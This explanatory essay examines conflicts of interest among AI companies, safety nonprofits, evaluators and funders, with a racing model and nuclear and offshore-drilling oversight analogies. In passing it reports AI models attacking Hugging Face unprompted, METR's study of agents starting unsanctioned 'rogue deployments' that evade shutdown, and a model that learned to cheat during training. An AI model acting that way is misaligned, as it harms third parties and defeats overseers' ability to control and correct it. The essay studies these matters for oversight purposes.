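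Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure it faced. He did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster, and he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

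Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits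 among companies in democratic countries, and an international agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon expressed support.

Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic was about to file for a share listing that might raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. According to the report, the companies treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company had been calling for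 regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson said OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei published other long warnings in January and November, and Quartz also read the January one partly as positioning. With three such essays in a year, one was likely to appear near the listing whatever his motives. The September essay also followed a summer of hacking incidents and a very public resignation, and either could explain its timing.

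Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the essay, as investors considered what a slowdown in AI would do to the economy. This is weak evidence against the theory, because a fall in the whole market doesn't show what investors thought about Anthropic. A slowdown could hurt most companies and still help the one leading in AI.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that if the leading companies arrange a slowdown, they may preserve their own lead. This theory easily explains Anthropic's proposal, since Anthropic was ahead in September. It is harder to explain why OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supported the proposal, since they could not all be ahead. Perhaps they expected a slowdown to protect all four companies from newcomers and cheaper open-weight models, or perhaps they thought it would never happen, so supporting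 it would do them no harm.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. The AP report also lists surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and the hacking incidents among the subjects that companies would prefer to avoid. Amodei's essay supports her on some of these but not on the hacking, which he used as a main reason to slow down. He also admitted that similar incidents had happened at Anthropic. A proper test of her claim would measure whether coverage of present harms fell when the companies issued their warnings.

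### The leaked bill

A company's lobbying may reveal more about its aims than its essays do. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

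This is good evidence that Anthropic looks after its own interests in Washington, but it doesn't fit the theory that the company wants rules to keep competitors out. A company with that aim would want expensive licences and strict government approval. The leaked bill looks more like what most large companies want, which is one light set of rules for the whole country.

Karpf (2026) makes a more modest accusation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Such a law would cost its rivals more. But a company that believed in its own practices would also want others to adopt them, so Anthropic's support for the law doesn't show which motive it has. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that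 would hurt it. Amodei's November essay proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which could slow a leading company more than most. If a bill that might pass includes those limits, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to take a position on them.

### Reasons to keep quiet

AI companies also have strong reasons to play down the dangers of their products. Customers may avoid a product that its maker calls unsafe, and victims can use a company's admissions in court. Politicians may respond to a warning by banning the product. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Warnings can also hurt a company's relations with the government, since President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

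Companies have acted on this incentive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. A company that wanted as much alarm as possible would be unlikely to discourage criticism in this way. OpenAI also left the June alert out of its first announcement about the Hugging Face breach.

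A general warning about future AI may make a company look powerful and responsible, while details about its current models can bring lawsuits or help competitors. We would expect a company with both incentives to be more open about the danger than about the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fits this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

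Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also raise it. Readers cannot see the redacted information, much as legislators could not see the photographs behind the missile estimates, but METR did see the evidence and was allowed to describe what was missing.

### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

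The writer Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), thinks the theories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all clearly false. He starts with experts who don't work for the big AI companies, citing a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

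Alexander also cites people who gave up money or position to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 and put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award, turned to activism that year. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, and Kokotajlo and Coxon also quit their companies. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

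His second argument is that the leaders of AI companies were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Sam Altman wrote about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI.

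Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The events of September give him some support. A company that wanted to sell shares caused a dip in the markets, annoyed a president who opposes regulation, and encouraged a senator who wants to ban its future products.

The survey is Alexander's best evidence, because most of the respondents had no AI company to promote. But researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and "disempowerment" covers outcomes in which nobody dies. Alexander also says outsiders are just as concerned as company staff, but he gives no comparable survey of the staff. Even so, the survey makes it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger to sell their products.

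The early warnings are equally good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears for the listing, but they don't show that his response was right. Suppose 100 people in 2013 were equally afraid of AI, and ten of them thought the best response was to build it carefully themselves. The people who run AI companies today would come from those ten, and their sincerity would not be evidence that the other 90 were wrong.

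The same selection continues inside the companies. When people stop believing the argument for working at the frontier and leave, as Coxon did, the staff who remain are more likely to accept it. Those who stay also have to defend the argument, and debaters in the experiment by Schwardmann and colleagues came to believe the side they had to argue. Years of work and valuable shares could influence beliefs more than a debate assignment does, though nobody has tested this on AI researchers.

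Sincerity also doesn't prevent people from choosing convenient remedies. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, told his followers that Amodei was surely sincere and that Amodei's business would also benefit from his proposals. Karpf thinks Amodei puts his commercial aims ahead of his concern, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". *What just happened?*, an essay about the AI safety community, argues that many members of the community accepted such reasoning about how to make AI go well but almost never criticised people who misused that reasoning. If so, companies with sincere leaders faced less criticism from the people best able to judge them.

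Alexander's essay shows that these companies have always had more than one motive. Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan for a coalition in 2017, Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits nine years later.

### When would profit-seeking companies slow down?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

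Each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both slow down to the speed of safety research. A firm therefore gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) by slowing down together with its rival, and a larger amount, (1 − g)α, by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. These two amounts are the thresholds in the main result. Below the first, the firms race. Above the second, racing at full speed is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that always races. Between them, either outcome can last.

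For example, if α is 50 percent a year, β is 30 percent, g is one half, and the risk is the same however far the firms go beyond the safe level, the thresholds are rates of 10 and 25 percent a year. The table converts these rates into the chance of at least one disaster within a year.

| Chance of disaster in a year beyond the safe level | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9.5 percent | Race |
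| 9.5 to 22 percent | Race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 22 percent | Can slow down together, and will not both race whatever happens |

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent over a decade comes to a little over 1 percent a year if he means only slightly more than 10. In this example, two firms that believed him and cared only about profit would still race. They might slow down if they also feared smaller disasters, since an attack that didn't kill everyone could still end their profits by leading governments to shut down the industry. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the public's losses. The percentages are not a forecast, because the real industry has more than two competitors and its spending affects how fast safety research advances.

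In the middle range, both firms are better off slowing down together, but neither can make that happen alone. A purely selfish firm would have good reason to call for everyone to slow down while continuing to race until the others agreed. Amodei's September plan is much like this, because Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators but left limits on speed to the industry as a whole. His call is weak evidence about his motives, since selfish and public-spirited companies would both make it.

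Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company can build a powerful model and keep it internal for months, gaining a lead before its rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, pacing can last only if rivals' delay in responding is short enough. With a discount rate of 25 percent a year and a disaster rate of 15 percent, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is less than about 2.4 years. If the disaster rate is 11 percent, the limit is about five months.

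### The November proposal for limits

By that reasoning, a company that wants a slowdown should let its rivals see how far it has got. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This supports the companies' warning that progress had sped up, although the data came from OpenAI.

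Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. Because the disclosure helps rivals, it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay would be. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes the accompanying proposal, under which companies would agree on limits based on this and other measures and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

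Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the companies decide for themselves when the safeguards are adequate, but too harsh if someone independent decides.

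Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. If companies could not lower their loss further, they would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, as in Anthropic's experiment with a model that learned to cheat.

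Pachocki had listed the same weakness himself, so Kaplan's objection is little reason to suspect him of resisting the limit because a competitor had proposed it. Outside analysts found more weaknesses, including that companies could game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still thought the limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. Pachocki also warned that loss is hard to compare between companies, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a common limit would slow OpenAI or Anthropic more.

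## AI safety nonprofits and evaluators

Many of the people who check AI companies from the outside work for nonprofits. Some of these nonprofits, called evaluators, test a company's models or examine its safety practices. Others do research, train newcomers or campaign for laws. They don't sell AI models, but much of their money comes from people who think AI is dangerous, and more of it may soon come from people who got rich from AI.

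### Who pays

The best-known large donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that may be deceptive.

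Coefficient gives two main reasons for this growth. Its staff think that AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years, and they expect new donors, so they want nonprofits to be large enough to use the new money well. Because of the first reason, nonprofits receive more money when the danger seems closer.

The new donors would mostly be people who hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion when the company listed its shares in November. At that valuation, the founders would keep about $4 billion each on average. The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5 percent of its own shares into a charitable fund.

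Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, because many of the donors also care about global health and animal welfare. The founders could also change their minds, since the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

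AI companies also support evaluators directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks clients to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, which it describes as significant. It relies on donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences.

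Governments pay for their own institutes. DSIT, the British science and technology department, planned to spend £66 million on the UK AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30. In October 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

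The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to a letter to appropriators published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration then asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The same request would have cut the budget of its parent agency, NIST, by more than a quarter, not counting projects Congress had added.

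### What the recipients could lose

The table gives the likely losses for an organisation that depends on each source of money.

| Source | If the danger shrank | If AI share prices fell | If it published an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Much of its income, since Coefficient could fund other causes | Some income, depending on how Moskovitz has invested | Possibly its next grant |
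| Donors with AI shares | Income from those who give because of the danger | Much of its income | The goodwill of donors who work at the company |
| Company contracts | Safety work, though companies would still want tests of ability | Contracts, if companies cut costs | Its next contract |
| Free use of models | Little, if companies still wanted outside tests | Some access, if companies cut costs | Access to the models |
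| UK government | Increases like the one in October | Little directly | Cooperation from companies |
| US government | Part of its budget | Little directly | Political support, if the result hurt American companies |

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI companies will shrink just when they most need checking. Whether they will need it most then depends on why the shares fall. If AI stops improving and customers lose interest, the danger will probably shrink as well. But if a model causes a disaster and investors flee, evaluators will have less money to do more work.

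A nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic's founders also has a reason not to harm the company. If a report by the nonprofit lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 percent, the founders' pledge would lose about $1.1 billion in value, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. But a nonprofit that expected $20 million of that money would lose only $200,000 from the drop. The larger risk to the nonprofit is that a donor would dislike the report and give the whole $20 million to someone else.

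METR now refuses all donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to them, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its funding. Other organisations have looser rules or none. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found no published policy on such donations at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

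Transformer expects Anthropic's employees to favour evaluators, alignment research and moderate policy work over groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development. If so, the money will help organisations grow if they think AI is dangerous enough to need checking but not so dangerous that Anthropic should stop developing it. This could happen even if everyone involved were sincere. The head of PauseAI US has already accused Coefficient of denying her group money because it serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to assess because Coefficient turns down many proposals.

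CAISI has a dual mandate. The budget request says it would use the extra money to test models for threats and to promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance". It could therefore justify its budget even if AI turned out to be safe, but finding that an American model was dangerous would make it harder to promote American dominance. CAISI is also supposed to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, and an alarming result there would help it both show a threat and promote American AI.

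The British institute's budget rose when the danger became more visible. Before the incidents, the government had planned to cut it slightly. If the extra £120 million covers four years, it will raise the planned budget by half. We can't yet say whether the budget would fall if the danger decreased.

Companies also fund government bodies. Britain is setting up a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to protect against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million more in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

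### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 White House adviser David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she traced more than $1 billion of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. These donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Weiss-Blatt called the network "top down" rather than grassroots.

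Open Philanthropy replied that it believed in technological progress and that leaders of both parties shared its concern about the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said the organisations were far less coordinated than Sacks supposed. He also said most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

Weiss-Blatt is right that the money comes from few people. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it provided a large share of the field's funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Funding has also grown, and Coefficient alone now expects to commit as much in one year as Weiss-Blatt counted in total.

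But Sacks had little evidence that the money caused the distrust. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show the effect of a few nonprofits. A better test would compare similar Americans who had and had not seen the campaigns. If Adelstein is right about what people fear, the campaigns cannot explain most of the distrust.

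The donors also have no obvious financial motive to spread fear, because they are giving their money away. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic, but Pollard reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. The survey of AI researchers also found widespread concern among people who mostly did not depend on these donors.

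Sacks's critics sometimes overlook that the organisations receiving the money do have a motive. Adelstein is right that rich people's belief that a risk is serious is no reason to doubt it, but their money affects which experts can work on it full time, and so which arguments the public hears most often. Sacks also has an interest, since he founded a venture capital firm and has long opposed regulating AI.

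### FrontierMath

The nonprofit Epoch AI's independence came into doubt over its FrontierMath benchmark because of a company's money, not because Epoch benefited from fear of AI. Epoch announced the benchmark, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the leading models could solve less than 2 percent of them. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent, and Epoch revealed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about the funding.

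Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly and asked before the November announcement, but did not receive permission until shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

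OpenAI wanted its model to score well and had access to most of the answers, so outsiders had good reason to doubt the score. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement.

For the last 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems, that would suggest it had benefited from seeing the answers. But with only 50 problems, if a model solves 25 percent of the others, chance alone could put its score on these anywhere from about 13 to 37 percent, so the comparison could expose a large unfair advantage but not one of five percentage points. OpenAI could also hire mathematicians to solve those 50 problems.

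Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about company funding and access to data before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3, which solved only about 10 percent of FrontierMath's problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had misreported its result, since the released model and the test conditions were different. But Epoch did publish a finding that was awkward for a customer. The finding did not end the relationship, and OpenAI has since hired Epoch again, including for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data.

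### Do they report against their own interest?

An evaluator that depends on donors who are worried about AI gains from finding danger. If it also needs access to a company's models, it has reason not to offend the company. We therefore need to look for reassuring results that might reduce its donations, as well as critical ones that might lead the company to withdraw access.

METR has published both alarming and reassuring findings about AI. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with the tools allowed. METR's *Why donate?* presents this reassuring result as one of the organisation's main achievements.

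METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR told its donors about this limit in its *Progress Report* (2026), and added that it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

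METR also predicted that robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would let others check the prediction.

METR has also criticised a company whose cooperation it needs. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. But METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement in smaller ways. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This is direct evidence that an incentive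 changed what an evaluator published, although we know about it only because METR voluntarily disclosed it.

Forecasts offer another test, because an organisation that exaggerates danger should usually predict faster progress than occurs. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best model then had an even chance of completing a task that would take a person about an hour. At that rate, the figure a year later would have been a little over three hours. By then METR was finding that agents could complete some software projects that would take people days or weeks. The comparison is rough, because the results of those projects were easy to check, but it suggests that METR's trend underestimated progress.

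In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed its forecast dates back by several years, even though this made the scenario's title look premature. It has since moved them earlier again. Forecasters who only wanted to raise alarm would have had little reason to push the dates back.

Open Philanthropy has also paid critics. In 2023 it held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and gave $225,000 to six winners. Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many in the field believed, and one essay was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The contest is to its credit, but the prizes were little more than 0.1% of what it committed to AI safety the following year. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticised the field's dependence on a few donors, including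 Coefficient.

These examples show that safety organisations sometimes publish results against their interest, but they don't show how often. Most of the evidence comes from METR, which has stricter rules about money than many others. Nobody has checked which of the studies these organisations started were later published, so we don't know how many reassuring results they left out. Advocacy groups are harder to judge than evaluators because many of them warn of an event that would happen only once, and the fact that it hasn't happened proves as little as a year without terrorist attacks.

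### People who move between them

The funders, companies and evaluators often hire from one another. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He then led work on its revised safety policy, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews.

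METR's staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to award grants at Open Philanthropy, and Tom Cunningham, who, like Barnes, came from OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood when he and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's website now lists him as staff. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute before he started Resolution. TNW reports that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep their staff, so large grants to nonprofits could make it harder for governments to do this work themselves.

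Some ties between evaluators and the companies they test are unavoidable, because few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and most of those people learned to do so at an AI company. That experience also helps them know what to look for. But someone who hopes to work at Anthropic, or whose friends already do, may hesitate to criticise it, even if their employer has never taken its money.

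*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no signs that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but it found nothing that would prevent such influence. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, so these groups don't all share the same funder. A stronger test would check whether evaluators with close ties to a company rate its models as safer than other evaluators do. Nobody appears to have done this, and there may be too few evaluators for a useful comparison.

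### Research that speeds up AI

Some of this work may also increase the danger. Epoch says that many of its projects may help advance AI, and cites its FrontierMath benchmark and its research on how models improve as they grow. A good benchmark shows a company where its models are weak and whether the latest changes have helped. Epoch says it takes on such projects to improve public understanding, and that its staff disagree about whether faster progress would be good. It therefore doesn't claim to be slowing AI down, but much of its money comes from a donor that supports it as part of the donor's own work on AI safety.

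Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that this gives it more money when its work matters most. It therefore gains financially when AI companies do well.

Nobody has measured how much any of this has accelerated AI. Companies can write their own benchmarks, and they spend far more on research than all the nonprofits combined. Sataua reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A nonprofit would have to make an unusually important discovery to change the pace noticeably.

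### The pay they give up

Many safety researchers could earn more at an AI company. Aline Lerner, who runs a company that coaches job applicants, described a $200,000 raise for a successful candidate, according to Fortune (2026). Turning down that raise for five years would mean giving up $1 million, plus any company shares, which have made many Anthropic employees rich. Barnes has said that METR's ability to recruit depends partly on its fundraising, because it has to compete with "skyrocketing" pay at the companies.

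If the danger from AI disappeared, a METR engineer could probably take a better-paid job, much as the doctors who fought smallpox could return to their national health services. This weakens the idea that such engineers exaggerate the danger for money. Someone who has spent ten years campaigning against AI would find it harder to change careers, and so has more to lose.

The gap in pay may also be narrowing. Coefficient now encourages the nonprofits it supports to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, so people who once gave up a great deal of pay to do this work may give up less in future. They also gain influence over policy, public attention and the belief that they are doing something important.

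No public survey seems to compare what people with the same skills earn at AI companies and at safety nonprofits. We know that some researchers have given up a great deal of money, but without such a survey we don't know whether they are typical.

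## Separating those who run a dangerous activity from those who oversee it

People who work for an AI company may hesitate to tell it to stop, and engineers may hesitate too if their ministry wants more nuclear power stations. A common remedy for a dual mandate is to give oversight to a separate body.

When oversight is moved to a separate body, inspectors no longer depend on managers who want more production for their promotions. Evidence of danger can reach people who have no reason to hide it, and the person who can stop the work doesn't lose revenue by doing so. But inspectors learn a lot from working beside the people they inspect, and from outside they may hear of problems late or never. Decisions also take longer when two bodies have to agree.

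Suppose the engineers in a combined agency spot 80 percent of dangerous plans, but their managers overrule them half the time. The agency then stops 40 percent of dangerous plans. A separate regulator that spots 60 percent and backs down a tenth of the time stops 54 percent. If it spots only 40 percent, it stops 36 percent, and the public was safer before the split. In general, an overseer that detects a share d of the dangers, and loses the argument over a share o of those, stops

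d(1 − o)

A split should lower o, but it may lower d as well.

### American nuclear power

From 1954 the law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote civilian nuclear power and to make it safe. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people. A study in the mid-1960s produced a far higher figure, but the commission did not release the study until 1973.

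Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while its research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. Most of the NRC's first staff had come from the AEC and brought their old habits with them.

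American reactors later became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But this improvement came after the Three Mile Island accident rather than straight after the split. Following the accident, the NRC wrote many new rules, and the power companies set up their own inspection body because they feared that another accident anywhere would close them all. Nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened under the AEC.

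The separate regulator still worried about companies' costs. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

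### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and inspected their rigs. The Interior Department created it in 1982 because an older agency had neglected revenue collection in favour of science, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

MMS could be careless about safety. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that it accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the animals of the Gulf of Mexico. MMS also required no changes after a consultant warned that the device for sealing a runaway well might not work in deep water.

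In April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Within about a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Revenue collection went to a separate office that October. A year later the rest of MMS became two bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety.

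Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the idea behind such reforms on many US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's scores for government programmes. Regulators that also had other jobs scored lower on average. However, governments may combine jobs when the work is complicated, which would lower the scores under any structure. Carrigan also found that keeping the jobs together is sometimes better than dividing them, because the people doing them need each other's information.

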